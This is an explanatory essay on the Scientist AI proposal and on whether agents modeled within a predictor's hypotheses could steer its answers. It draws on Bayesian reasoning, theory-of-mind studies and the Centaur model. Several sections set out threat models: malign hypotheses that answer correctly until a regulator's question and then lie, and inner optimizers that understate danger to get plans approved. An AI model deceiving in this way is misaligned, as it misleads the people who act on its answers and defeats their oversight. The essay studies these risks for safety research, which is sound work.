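# Agents inside a world model's hypotheses: can the people and AIs a predictor models come to steer its answers?

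## Background: a system that explains its data, and the agents in its explanations

AI safety researchers have proposed systems that explain data and answer questions about the world while having no goals of their own. Most of the data for such a system comes from people, and a growing share comes from AI systems. Much of it exists because its author wanted something, such as a sale or a vote. A good explanation of this data has to include those authors and their aims. Researchers disagree about whether the authors could then influence the system's answers, partly because they disagree about what counts as influence.

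Suppose a doctor asks such a system whether a new migraine drug works. The system has two published trials, the manufacturer's advertisements and a few hundred forum posts, nearly all of them enthusiastic. Relieved patients may have written the posts because the drug works, or the manufacturer may have paid for them. A system that could not represent the manufacturer's wish to sell would attribute the posts to relieved patients and overrate the drug, so its explanation has to include the manufacturer. But if the manufacturer did pay for the posts, it did so to change what readers believe, and the system is now one of those readers, giving an answer that the doctor will act on.

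### How the Scientist AI works

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to build a system of this kind, called the Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides the system into two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the observations and gives each theory a weight. An inference machine takes a question and a candidate answer, and uses the weighted theories to estimate the probability that the answer is right. The theories consist of statements linked by cause and effect, and they can refer to things that nobody observed, such as a payment that prompted a forum post.

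The system is split this way because describing how the world works is far simpler than answering questions about it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Go, whose rules fit on a page of code, while playing it well takes a large neural network. Questions about the world are often harder still, because answering them requires reasoning from effects back to causes. It is easy to say how likely grass is to be wet if it rains, but saying how likely it is to have rained if the grass is wet requires weighing snow, sprinklers and everything else that wets grass. The inference machine is therefore a neural network that learns to approximate the calculation, partly by training on examples that the world model generates. With more computing power, it should get closer to the one probability for each question that is correct given the theories and the data.

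A formal version of the proposal followed in the summer of 2026, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The paper calls the inference machine the Predictor and the part that proposes theories the Explainer. The Explainer suggests unobserved facts that may bear on a question, such as "the manufacturer paid this author", and the Predictor estimates their probability. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor might output 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

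The division of labor changed along with the names. In 2025 the world model supplied the weights, whereas in 2026 the Explainer only nominates candidates and every probability comes from the Predictor. In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call the two parts the "generator" and the "estimator". They accept that the generator may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, provided that the estimator evaluates them neutrally. The design therefore relies almost entirely on the Predictor's weights, and so on the arithmetic behind them.

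### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A hypothesis, or theory, is a possible explanation of how the data came about, precise enough to assign the data a probability. Its prior is its weight before anyone looks at the data. Its likelihood is the probability it assigns to the observed data. Its posterior, the weight after seeing the data, is the prior times the likelihood, rescaled so that the posteriors of all hypotheses add up to one.

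The drug case illustrates the steps, using invented numbers and only two hypotheses for simplicity. Suppose several sentences recur word for word across supposedly unrelated accounts, which would be odd for real patients but not for paid writers.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of the posts | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Chance that a new trial finds a benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug works and relieved patients wrote the posts | 0.889 | 0.01 | 0.0089 | 0.29 | 0.9 |
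| The drug does not work and the manufacturer paid for the posts | 0.111 | 0.20 | 0.0222 | 0.71 | 0.1 |

The system answers the question "will a new independent trial find a benefit?" by averaging the two forecasts in the last column, weighted by the posteriors, which gives 0.29 × 0.9 + 0.71 × 0.1, or about 0.33. Weighted by the priors, before the posts came in, the average was 0.81. Including an agent in an explanation often protects the answer from that agent. Here, the hypothesis that includes a scheming manufacturer now has most of the weight, and the forecast has fallen, which is the opposite of what the manufacturer wants.

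The table uses a description-length prior, which halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit needed to describe it. A bit is one yes-or-no choice in a written description. The paid-posts hypothesis has more to spell out, and the example assumes that this takes three extra bits, so it gets one-eighth the weight of the other hypothesis, which makes the priors 1/9 and 8/9. The halving matches the odds of producing a description by tossing a coin for each bit. A given ten-bit description comes up once in 1,024 tries on average, and a given eleven-bit description comes up half as often. The weights also have to shrink because the number of possible descriptions doubles with each added bit. If the weight of each description didn't fall about as fast, the total would grow without limit. Ray Solomonoff's universal prior applies the same rule to all computer programs.

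A hypothesis with *k* extra bits therefore has to fit the data 2ᵏ times better to be equally probable. The paid-posts hypothesis started out eight times less probable than its rival but fit the data twenty times better, so it ended up 2.5 times as probable. The number of bits a hypothesis needs depends on the language it is written in. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of that language an important question but don't settle it.

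The Scientist AI averages over hypotheses rather than picking the best one because more than one may fit the data equally well. Suppose two theories do, and one gives a proposed action a 40% chance of doing harm while the other gives it none. A system that settles on one theory will report 40% or zero, depending on an accident of training. The average, 20%, reflects what the data support. Bengio and colleagues point out that ordinary ways of training neural networks do nothing to discourage putting all belief in a single explanation, and they regard the resulting overconfidence as a safety hazard. In the account of Fornasiere and colleagues, the Scientist AI also has no drive to run an experiment that would decide between the two theories, and only reports the average.

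Averaging also limits how much any one hypothesis can change an answer. If a hypothesis has a weight of 1% when the system answers a question, it can move the answer by at most one percentage point. That is reassuring for most purposes, but less so where people act on small probabilities, as they do with catastrophic risks. The weight also depends on the question, because a question that stipulates unusual circumstances gives more weight to the hypotheses under which those circumstances were likely.

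### Agents and steering

For the purpose of explaining data, an agent is something whose behavior we can predict well by assuming that it chooses actions to reach its goals, given its beliefs. The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". People, cats and companies all qualify. We could describe a thermostat as wanting the room at 20 degrees, but its wiring predicts its behavior just as well, so the description doesn't improve our predictions. A modeled agent is an agent that a hypothesis represents. An agent-containing hypothesis, such as the paid-posts story, explains the data partly by what such agents want and believe.

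Bengio and colleagues judge whether an AI system is itself an agent by three properties, each a matter of degree: the actions open to it, its intelligence, and its goal-directedness. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program, for example, prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it acquires one if its designers penalize errors on one class twice as heavily. The Scientist AI is meant to have great intelligence, very few possible actions, and no goal-directedness.

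Steering is narrower than influence. An agent steers an answer when the answer shifts because of what the agent wants it to cause, rather than because of evidence about the question. A rough check is to keep the question and the evidence fixed, change only what the reader will do with the answer, and see whether the answer changes. If the doctor's system reports a higher number when the doctor is about to place an order, something is steering it. The check can miss cases where the agent behaves the same way regardless of what the reader will do, as when an imitated salesman gives his pitch to people who aren't buying.

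When a novelist writes a villain, the villain's aims determine every line he speaks, and a careful novelist may know those aims better than her own. But he wants things from the other characters, and she picks his words because such a man would say them, so nobody is steering her. The villain would be steering her if she found herself answering her publisher's letters in the villain's interest.

A chess player who predicts that her opponent will take the bishop relies on the opponent's wish to win. That wish is ordinary evidence, because it affects the prediction only through the move it will produce, which is the thing being predicted. The case is harder if the opponent knows she is being studied and plays a certain reply in three early games so that the player will count on it in the fourth. The plan works if the player takes the habit at face value, but if she gives some weight to the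 possibility of a trap, the early games become evidence about a person who sets traps. The forum posts work the same way. Whether planted evidence steers an answer depends largely on whether the predictor's hypotheses include someone who planted it.

A forecast can also carry a person's influence without being steered by that person. Suppose someone asks for the text of the speech that a senator will give tomorrow in support of a bill. An accurate forecast is a persuasive speech, and it may well persuade the person who reads it. But the senator chose her words for tomorrow's audience, and the forecast repeats them because they are what she will say. A system that returns only probabilities carries much less of her influence, since "0.8" in reply to "will she mention taxes?" has little persuasive force.

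Self-fulfilling forecasts are the hardest case for the definition. For example, publishing a 90% chance of a bank run could frighten depositors into one, while publishing a 5% chance could keep them calm, so either forecast would be accurate once published. The evidence doesn't determine which forecast to give, so something else must, and any preference about banks that influenced the choice would be steering. In the 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to ordinary program code around the Predictor, and that code has to follow explicit criteria that people can audit.

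### Four routes from an agent to an output

There are four situations in which people speak of an agent "inside" a predictor influencing what comes out, and they call for different remedies.

In the mildest case, the user asks what an agent will say. The doctor asks how the manufacturer's representative will present the drug at Thursday's conference, and the system produces a fluent sales pitch. The representative's aims shape every sentence of the pitch, which is appropriate because the doctor asked about the representative. The pitch does harm only if someone reads it as a statement about the drug.

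A problem arises if the doctor asks whether the drug works and the system answers as the representative would. Language models are prone to this. Bengio and colleagues describe how a model trained to continue human text takes on a persona that fits its prompt, and may infer that such a person has a certain goal and write words that serve it. A prompt that reads like advertising copy, for example, gets more advertising copy. The aims of the character the model portrays then steer the answer, even if no real salesman is involved. The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects to the whole plan because such a system would be hard to train without human data, and training on human data brings back a model that can play a malicious character. Bengio's group hopes to avoid the problem by recording most text as evidence that someone said something, without settling whether it is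 true.

A predictor that averages over hypotheses may give real weight to one in which an agent chooses the predictions. In this malign hypothesis, the agent's predictions have all been correct so far, but it will make a false one when a regulator asks whether to approve the drug, because it wants the drug approved. The paid-posts hypothesis also includes a schemer, but there the manufacturer chose only the posts, and the forecast for the new trial follows from the drug being useless. The malign hypothesis fits all past data as well as its honest rival, so only the prior can favor one over the other. Bengio and colleagues discuss hypotheses with hidden goals, an idea they credit to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. They argue that a hidden agenda takes extra bits to describe, that ten extra bits already reduce the prior 1,024-fold, and that the agenda would probably also make the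 hypothesis fit the real data less well. They add that the threat needs more research.

Finally, the trained network might pursue goals of its own, with no hypothesis involved. Training could happen to produce weights that give accurate probabilities on most questions but understate the danger of a harmful plan whenever a low number would get it approved. Researchers call such a goal-seeking process an inner optimizer.

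An inner optimizer and a malign hypothesis might look identical from outside, since each gives good answers until a bad one brings an advantage, but they cause errors in different places. Bengio and colleagues treat the posterior as the target and the trained Predictor as an approximation to it. An inner optimizer makes the Predictor deviate from the posterior, so training that brings the Predictor closer to the posterior works against it. A malign hypothesis with enough weight puts the error in the posterior itself, and a Predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would reproduce it. The paper's safety theorem bounds the chance that training yields a dangerous Predictor, but it uses the posterior to measure danger. The paper separately assumes that the posterior, once guarded, is safe enough.

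### Predicting agents and being one

The central claim behind the Scientist AI is that predicting agents is different from being one. Bengio and colleagues distinguish honest forecasts of what agents will do, and what will follow from it, from predictions made in order to bring something about. An honest Predictor can model planning and deception in others and, if asked, can even forecast the effects of releasing its own answers. They write that the posterior can contain models of malicious agents "without being one". Human scholarship suggests this is possible, since a historian can reconstruct a swindler's reasoning in detail and remain honest.

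LawZero illustrates the other side of the contrast with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants his forecast of the result to come true. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game. He has both a way to change what he is predicting and a reason to do it, and the Scientist AI's training is supposed to remove the reason. The training signal depends only on how well the probabilities fit a fixed set of data, not on what happens after someone uses an answer, so training doesn't reward the Predictor for influencing events. The Predictor also has no memory from one question to the next, which makes a plan that spans many answers harder to carry out.

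In an interview with Bengio, the podcast host Rob Wiblin compared the system to a weather model, which tries to predict the weather and does not care what the weather is. The comparison fits the Predictor but is less apt for its subject matter, because no part of the weather wants a particular forecast, while the manufacturer in the doctor's question does. A system that predicts agents without being one, and has no goals of its own, can still give an answer that someone else's goals have shifted. This happens when a model answers as a salesman, and it would happen if a malign hypothesis had enough weight.

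In a comment on the forum post that announced the 2025 paper, Raymond D objected that the line between agents and non-agents is much less sharp than the paper makes it. A network trained to rate chess moves by quality counts as a classifier, but if someone plays the move it rates highest, the same network counts as a chess player. Only the label on its output has changed. A language model can likewise be described as "merely" predicting the next word. A system can therefore sound non-agentic under some description, but this shows very little about whether it is safe.

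A reply in the same discussion shifted attention from how systems are described to how they are trained. One extreme is a system trained on a company's share price over several years, with constant feedback from the market. Training keeps its outputs because of their effects on the world, and a competent system of this kind is almost certain to be a powerful agent. At the other extreme, the training signal depends only on the outputs themselves, and a dangerous agent could arise only by accident or through later use. This ranking of risks seems right, and it gives the word "non-agentic" some meaning beyond a label. But it does not reduce the risk to zero or answer the chess example, where the agency comes from the person who plays the recommended move. Bengio and colleagues accept the point about the chess example, writing that their guarantees do not prevent anyone from using the Predictor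 as part of an agentic system.

An answer can do damage even if no agent has steered it. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* gives the hypothetical example of someone who asks how to cure cancer and gets a sequence of steps, one of which is to build an AI agent to work on the problem. The answer might be true and unsteered, but anyone who followed it would still build the agent.

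## Why explaining human data calls for goal-directed agents

Somebody's wants and beliefs shaped the forum posts about the migraine drug, as wants and beliefs shape most human text and behavior. Suppose an explanation that includes them is shorter than one that leaves them out, and also predicts better when circumstances change. Then a system that rewards short, accurate explanations will come to use hypotheses that contain agents, whether or not its designers planned for them. A system that combines a description-length prior with a likelihood rewards such explanations, because the prior favors shortness and the likelihood favors accuracy.

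Hardly anyone disputes that people's wants and beliefs shape what they write. Whether mentioning them makes an explanation of that writing shorter depends on the data, and a small example with invented numbers shows how.

### A walker's routes in bits

Suppose someone records forty of a woman's walks to a shop in a town with a grid of streets, noting at each corner whether she goes north, south, east or west. Each walk is twelve blocks long, which makes 480 steps in total. Recording one of four directions takes two bits, so the full record takes 960 bits. The walks start at forty different corners on all sides of the shop, so no route repeats and no direction is much more common than the others.

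The rival description is "she is heading for the shop and avoids hills". Singling out the shop among 1,024 corners takes 10 bits, and singling out a dislike of hills from a list of sixteen tastes takes 4. The description also needs a general rule that turns a destination and a taste into a route, which might take 100 bits. (Both descriptions can use the same street map and starting corners, so those costs cancel.)

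She will sometimes stray from the rule, and the description has to record where. An efficient code uses log₂(1/*p*) bits for an event of probability *p*. If the rule gives the right next step 95% of the time, each of the 456 expected steps takes 0.07 bits, and each of the 24 unexpected steps, which could go in any of three directions, takes about 5.9 bits.

| Part of the description | Step by step | By goal |
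|---|---|---|
| Planning rule | none | 100 bits |
| Location of the shop | none | 10 bits |
| Dislike of hills | none | 4 bits |
| The steps themselves | 960 bits | 176 bits |
| Total | 960 bits | 290 bits |

The goal-based hypothesis needs 114 more bits than one that treats every step as a random pick among four directions, so its prior is 2¹¹⁴ times smaller. But it makes the recorded steps about 2⁷⁸⁴ times more probable, so after forty walks the random-pick hypothesis has practically no weight left.

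Shallow statistics do better on easier data. If all forty walks had started at her front door, we could describe one route in 24 bits and add that she repeats it. With the same allowance for straying, the total is about 200 bits, 90 fewer than the goal-based description. Much text can also be predicted without a theory of the author, such as the end of a business letter or the next lines of a bus timetable. But many people can share one planning rule. Each further walker with a fixed twelve-block route adds 24 bits if described by habit and 14 if described by destination and taste, so the goal-based description is shorter again with more than ten such walkers. A large collection of human text has millions of authors, so the same saving could apply there.

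The descriptions differ most when something changes. Suppose her way from the station runs along Mill Street, and the council closes it for repairs, leaving two equally long detours, one of which climbs a hill. A table of past routes still predicts Mill Street or makes no prediction. The goal-based account reruns the planning rule on the altered map and predicts the flat detour, even if she has never walked it. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) presents a model that works this way, inferring the goal of a figure moving through a simple animated world and then predicting what the figure will do when the constraints change.

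### The intentional stance

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) connects the intentional stance (predicting behavior from goals and beliefs) to compression. He considers a picture made of 900 black or white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but if the picture is a row of black bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer. By his criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description. The walker's goal is a real pattern in this sense, regardless of what goes on in her head.

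Dennett's main example comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. The rule predicts every future state perfectly. In principle, someone could build a computer out of the cells and program it to play chess. An observer who takes the intentional stance toward that computer only has to work out White's best move, while an observer who sticks to the rule has to calculate a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand generations, and could get every cell right without noticing the chess game. Dennett thinks the intentional stance saves just as much work in ordinary life. It lets anyone predict that a person will duck when a brick comes flying, which would be impossible to predict by tracing photons and neurotransmitters.

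The observer of the Life grid can see every cell, so the intentional stance mainly saves calculation. With the walker it also shortens the description, because a physical account would first have to specify the state of her brain, which would take vastly more than 114 bits. How finely a hypothesis has to model her mind is a separate question. The stance still leaves many possibilities open. Dennett estimates that in chess it usually eliminates only ninety percent of the legal moves, which saves about 3.3 bits a move.

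### Inverse planning

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the stance into a calculation. Planning goes from a goal to actions, and inverse planning goes from observed actions back to the goals that probably produced them:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the formula is Bayes' rule with goals as the hypotheses. The middle term is the likelihood, or how probable the actions would be if the agent had that goal. To calculate it, Baker and colleagues assume that the agent tries to reach its goal by the shortest route. The agent picks each move with a probability proportional to exp(*β* × value), where a high *β* describes an agent that nearly always picks the best move and a low *β* an erratic one. The last term is the goal's prior probability.

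Suppose the walker could be heading for the shop or the library, and each has a prior of 0.5. She turns into a street that 80% of people bound for the shop take, but only 20% of those bound for the library. Multiplying each prior by the matching percentage gives 0.4 for the shop and 0.1 for the library, so the shop's probability rises to 0.8. On a Sunday, when the shop is probably shut and its prior is only 0.1, the products are 0.08 and 0.18, so the shop's probability after the same turn is only 0.31. To forecast her next turn, the model averages the forecasts for the two goals, weighted by these probabilities, as the Scientist AI does with its hypotheses.

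Baker and colleagues then tested whether people infer goals in this way. Sixteen participants watched short animations of a circle moving through a simple maze toward one of three marked points, A, B or C. The researchers told them the circle was an intelligent alien. Each of the 99 animations paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each destination was. The researchers then compared the average ratings with several models' predictions. The best model, which allowed the goal to change along the way, had a correlation of 0.97 with the ratings, compared with 0.82 for a model with a single fixed goal.

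A crude heuristic, which used only the circle's latest move and picked whatever lay in that direction, reached 0.96 because most paths were easy to read. It failed where the earlier part of the path mattered. Some mazes had a gap in the wall that offered a shortcut to B. When the circle went around the wall instead, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, although the latest moves fitted both equally well. The heuristic did not predict this difference. In a second experiment, participants saw the whole path and judged what the circle had been heading for earlier. The changing-goal model scored 0.95, the heuristic 0.91 and the fixed-goal model 0.57.

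The study shows that inverse planning closely matches how people interpret simple movements, and that a shortcut that doesn't model the agent's plan usually gives the same answer. It can't show that anyone inferred the right goals, because the circles had no goals.

### Different goals behind the same behavior

Baker and colleagues call the inference from actions to goals ill-posed, because the actions alone don't single out one goal. This is usually called the identifiability problem. Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026), in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, point out that any behavior is optimal under some cost function. For example, the walker's goal could have been to take exactly those 480 steps. A description-length prior gives that goal very little weight, because writing it down takes the full 960 bits.

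Similar hypotheses about her preferences are harder to tell apart. Suppose Mill Street is shut and the only flat detour is ten blocks longer than the way over the hill. Her forty walks show that she dislikes hills, but perhaps avoiding one never added more than two blocks. "She will walk up to three extra blocks to avoid a hill" and "She will walk up to fifteen extra blocks to avoid a hill" are about equally long and fit every recorded step equally well, but the first predicts that she will go over the hill today and the second predicts that she will take the detour.

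Dennett thinks some ties of this kind are never resolved. He imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who both reliably predict the behavior of a woman called Ella over the long run, using different accounts of what she believes and wants. They disagree in some crucial cases, and each attributes his errors to noise. In Dennett's view, there may be no deeper fact that makes one of them right.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that knowing the agent's goal does not remove the difficulty. Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B to help as many patients as possible. It has learned the exact effects of both treatments in its training environment. Now it meets patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. One causal model that fits all the earlier data implies that A will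 help 20% of these patients and B 80%. Another model that fits the data equally well implies 80% for A and 40% for B. The AI will choose B if it has learned the first model and A if it has learned the second, and nothing in its past behavior reveals which one it has learned.

Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition for when an observer can rule out a decision after a known change of this kind. The observer's chances improve if the new circumstances were common in the old data, or if there are records from several environments. For example, it would help to have seen the walker during an earlier season of roadworks. If the observer knows that something has changed but not how, they can't use past behavior to rule out any decision.

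These results are worst-case because they cover every causal model that fits the data, however contrived. A system with a prior gives the contrived models little weight and can always report an average, but that average depends on the prior wherever behavior doesn't determine the answer.

### Do trained networks model people this way?

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argued that language models represent people's beliefs and goals, at least sometimes and approximately, though a network could in principle predict text without doing so. He treats a text as the product of a writer's intention to communicate, which the writer forms from their beliefs and desires. The training data contain only the texts, but continuing a text well often requires guessing about its author. For example, almost nobody believes that rutabagas are sentient, but a plausible next sentence in an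 essay setting out the best evidence for it depends on what else someone who believed it would believe.

To illustrate the idea, Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles from an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and a third believed both, even though the sets contradicted each other. No article was labeled with its author's type. After five of an article's ten statements, a simple classifier could recover the type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the average for one type of author, the network wrote statements of that type 89% of the time. He also cites a network that other researchers had trained on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single unit tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and forcing its value up or down changed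 the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

Classifiers of this kind, called linear probes, have since become a standard tool. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, a 2026 paper, applied them to ordinary language models reading sequences from forty artificial processes, each with a hidden state that the model never saw. The probes recovered the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states, including information that the odds of the next symbol don't contain. An author's mind is far more complicated than these processes, but the result suggests that predicting data can lead a network to track the hidden causes of that data.

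A probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) tested directly whether three models with 14 to 405 billion parameters use information about beliefs. In its stories, two people each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. The paper found that the models tag characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance and look up the tags when the question comes. To confirm this, the researchers copied the internal state that held the tag from a story where the correct answer was tea into one where it was coffee. The model then answered beer, the drink at the tagged position in the second story. Word associations alone are unlikely to produce an answer that is wrong for both stories. The test used 80 simple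 stories that the model already got right, so it explains how the models succeed but doesn't measure how often they do.

Language models do sometimes fail to track what characters believe. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that separately recover what a character believes and what is true in the story. The model's representation of the truth is fairly stable, but its representation of the character's belief shifts with irrelevant changes in wording. Small changes to classic false-belief tests, such as making a bag transparent, also cause errors. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) attributes many of these errors to weak knowledge of the physical world rather than a failure to represent beliefs, and reports that spelling out the physical implications fixes many of them.

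The evidence on goals is newer. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied messages in which someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. The messages came in pairs with identical endings, and only the opening showed what the sender wanted. A probe recovered the sender's wish almost perfectly in six models. When the message only implied the wish, for example by calling the object a birthday present or a portfolio piece, accuracy was 87% to 95%, compared with 65% for a classifier that only counted words. Accuracy on stated wishes was 99% in two models trained only to predict text, so that training alone seems to have been enough for them to learn to infer what a sender wants.

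Kwon also found that a model can represent a person's goal without that goal directing what the model writes. One model's internal state revealed the sender's wish perfectly, but the model still offered unwanted feedback in about a third of its replies to people who only wanted recognition.

A modeled person's goals also differ from the network's own. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found 122 attention heads, components that move information between words, whose outputs reveal a coding model's next sub-task before it writes the code. Copying those outputs into the model while it worked on a program in another language usually made it carry out the same sub-task there. These outputs guide what the network itself writes, whereas the wish in Kwon's study belonged to the person who wrote the message. A representation of someone else's goal in a network is no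 evidence that the network pursues that goal.

### How strong is the "must"?

In principle, a predictor could explain human data without using agents. A list of habits is enough to predict a person whose circumstances never change, and a complete physical description of a brain, if anyone could write one, could predict its owner without mentioning goals. How much a predictor needs agents depends on the data and the questions. The need is weak for formulaic text and for questions about more of the same. It grows with the number and variety of authors, and it is strongest for questions about situations that no record covers. People would consult the Scientist AI largely about such situations, so its designers should expect agents in its hypotheses.

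The studies of trained networks support this for beliefs in short stories and for simple wishes. None tests whether a network represents a motive that someone is trying to hide, which is what the paid-posts hypothesis requires.

The pressure to model agents also doesn't guarantee that the predictor will infer the right motive. A manufacturer that pays for posts to sell more of the drug might produce the same posts as one that wants to raise its share price before selling the company, but the two would behave differently once the company was sold.

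## Coarse models of agents and detailed simulations of minds

A hypothesis can include a person without modeling her in detail. The paid-posts hypothesis needed only a manufacturer that wanted to sell, and the hypothesis about the walker's routes needed only a destination and a dislike of hills. A more detailed hypothesis is more accurate but takes more computation to use. The level of detail also affects whether anything inside the hypothesis could work out a plan of its own.

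### A scale of detail

Suppose the doctor asks whether the manufacturer's representative will mention the drug's side effects in her talk on Thursday. There are at least five ways to model the representative, shown here with invented numbers.

| Model of the representative | What it predicts | What it costs | Could it work out a new plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% of such talks mention side effects, so the chance is 30% | One number | No |
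| Goals plus noise | She usually picks whichever listed option sells more | A value for each option | No, it only picks from the list |
| Goals, beliefs and limited planning | She expects a hostile question, so she brings up a mild side effect first | With ten options at each step, looking three steps ahead means checking 1,000 sequences | Yes, but only by combining listed options |
| Fitted cognitive model | How her own choices change with experience | Records of many past choices | Only if its equations include planning |
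| Step-by-step simulation of her mind | Her exact words, even in reply to a question nobody has asked before | A full account of her mental state and the computing power to run it, which nobody has | Yes, any plan she could think of |

Psychologists build a fitted cognitive model by treating the person as an agent with beliefs, values and a rule for choosing, and estimating the agent's settings from her record. Suppose the representative opens each talk with either price or safety, and values the price opening at 0.6 and the safety opening at 0.5. A standard learning rule moves a value part of the way toward the latest result, and her learning rate of 0.3 sets how far. If a safety opening goes well, which counts as 1, its value rises by 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.15, to 0.65. That is higher than the 0.6 for price, so the model predicts that she will open with safety next time. Ostwald and colleagues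 add an error rate for actions that depart from the agent's decision. With an error rate of 10%, the model gives a 90% chance that she opens with safety.

This model matches the representative more closely than the planning model does, but it plans less, because it chooses between two openings without predicting how the audience will respond. Fidelity to a person and the ability to plan are therefore partly separate, although a complete simulation would have both.

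### Why a coarse model can't plot against its user

To devise a strategy against someone, a process has to compare possible actions by their effects on that person. A base rate only records how often something happened. The goals-plus-noise model compares options, but only those on a list someone else wrote. The planning model can surprise its designers, as the walker's model did when it predicted a detour she had never taken, but it can't devise a strategy against the doctor because its options are things to say on stage and its beliefs are about the audience. A full simulation of the representative could, because she can wonder who will read her answers and what those readers will do next.

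Chess offers a cleaner test, because the same engine can appear in a hypothesis as a single number or as a running program. Chess ratings predict results with a simple formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

An engine rated 3,500 has an expected score of 0.9998 per game against a strong club player rated 2,000, so the club player would take about two points from 10,000 games. The forecast is excellent, but the rating formula doesn't include the positions of the pieces. It can't be used to predict how the engine will answer the club player's next bishop move, or to find a move that exploits his mistakes.

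Now suppose the hypothesis contains the engine's program, and the predictor runs it with the same settings and thinking time. The predictor then predicts the engine's actual reply by searching for the move that hurts the club player most, which may be one that nobody has ever played. The predictor now contains a strategy against him that nobody wrote into the hypothesis.

Even the running engine is dangerous only as a chess opponent, because it can only choose legal moves and evaluate positions. It can't try to talk the club player out of playing. A detailed simulation of a person has no such limits. The worry about detailed models therefore applies mainly to agents with broad knowledge and many possible actions, such as people and general-purpose AI systems.

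Keeping models coarse doesn't stop real agents outside the predictor from planning how to influence its answers. The manufacturer's marketing department can still plan convincing forum posts in as much detail as it likes, and those posts will end up in the data. A coarse model of the manufacturer may even make the predictor easier to mislead, because it accounts for fewer of the manufacturer's tricks.

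### From quantum physics to psychology

A preference for short descriptions doesn't guarantee coarse models. "The engine plays the best move" is a short hypothesis, but working out what it predicts takes an enormous search. If anything makes a predictor favor coarse models, it must be the amount of computation needed to run detailed ones.

Bengio and colleagues argue that limited computing power has this effect automatically. To weigh a theory, the system needs its likelihood, which usually takes too much computation to calculate exactly, so the neural network estimates it. A highly detailed theory tends to give high probability to only a few arrangements of the data. A network without enough computing power for the exact calculation will probably miss those arrangements, underestimate the likelihood and give the theory too little weight.

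The forty walks show how large the effect could be. The goal-based account needed 176 bits to record the woman's steps. Suppose a theory of her individual neurons, worked out exactly, would need only 60 bits. A network that can't do the calculation has to guess what the theory implies, and if its guesses are no better than chance, the steps will take 960 bits. The neuron-level theory would then look 784 bits worse than the goal-based account, although it would be 116 bits better if worked out exactly. The prior would also penalize the neuron-level theory for its length.

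Bengio and colleagues illustrate the argument with examples from the sciences. The equations of quantum physics apply to every molecule, but solving them for large systems takes too much computation. Chemists therefore use approximations that are less accurate and less general but feasible to compute. For still larger systems, biologists predict more abstract properties, such as whether a cell will divide, without describing the cell's full quantum state.

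Psychology adds another level of description. "She wants to sell the drug" replaces an unmanageable description of her brain, and from it we can predict that she will play down the side effects, though not the exact words she will use. If the argument holds, a Scientist AI would normally represent people by their goals, beliefs and habits, for the same reason that biologists don't solve quantum equations.

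Bengio and colleagues don't address a weakness in this argument. In their design, more computing power brings the network closer to the correct posterior, which they present as a strength. But the correct posterior penalizes a theory only for its length and its poor fit to the data, so the bias toward theories that need little computation comes from the network's errors. As computing power grows, those errors shrink and detailed simulations become feasible. The protection would then fade as the system became more capable, unless the prior itself penalized computation.

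Theories that need little computation also have an advantage only where they predict well. Bengio and colleagues expect the choice of theory to depend on the context, and chemists still use quantum calculations for small molecules. Similarly, a predictor might use rough psychology for most people but run a detailed model for a question about one person's reasoning, if it has enough compute and the answer depends on the detail.

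### Centaur and the prediction of human choices

One large test of how far a predictor can get without simulating minds is Centaur, a language model trained to predict what people choose in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They put 160 experiments into words, with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices, to make a dataset called Psych-101. A typical transcript contains instructions to choose between two slot machines, followed by each choice and its payout. They started from Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained a small set of added weights on the participants' choices alone.

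They then tested Centaur on people it had not seen. It gave the choices people actually made an average probability (geometric mean) of 64%, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for models psychologists had designed for the individual tasks. It beat those specialized models in all but one experiment. It also handled some changes to the tasks. Psych-101 contained no games with exactly three slot machines, but on such a game Centaur gave people's choices a probability of 66%, while the specialized model gave them 38%.

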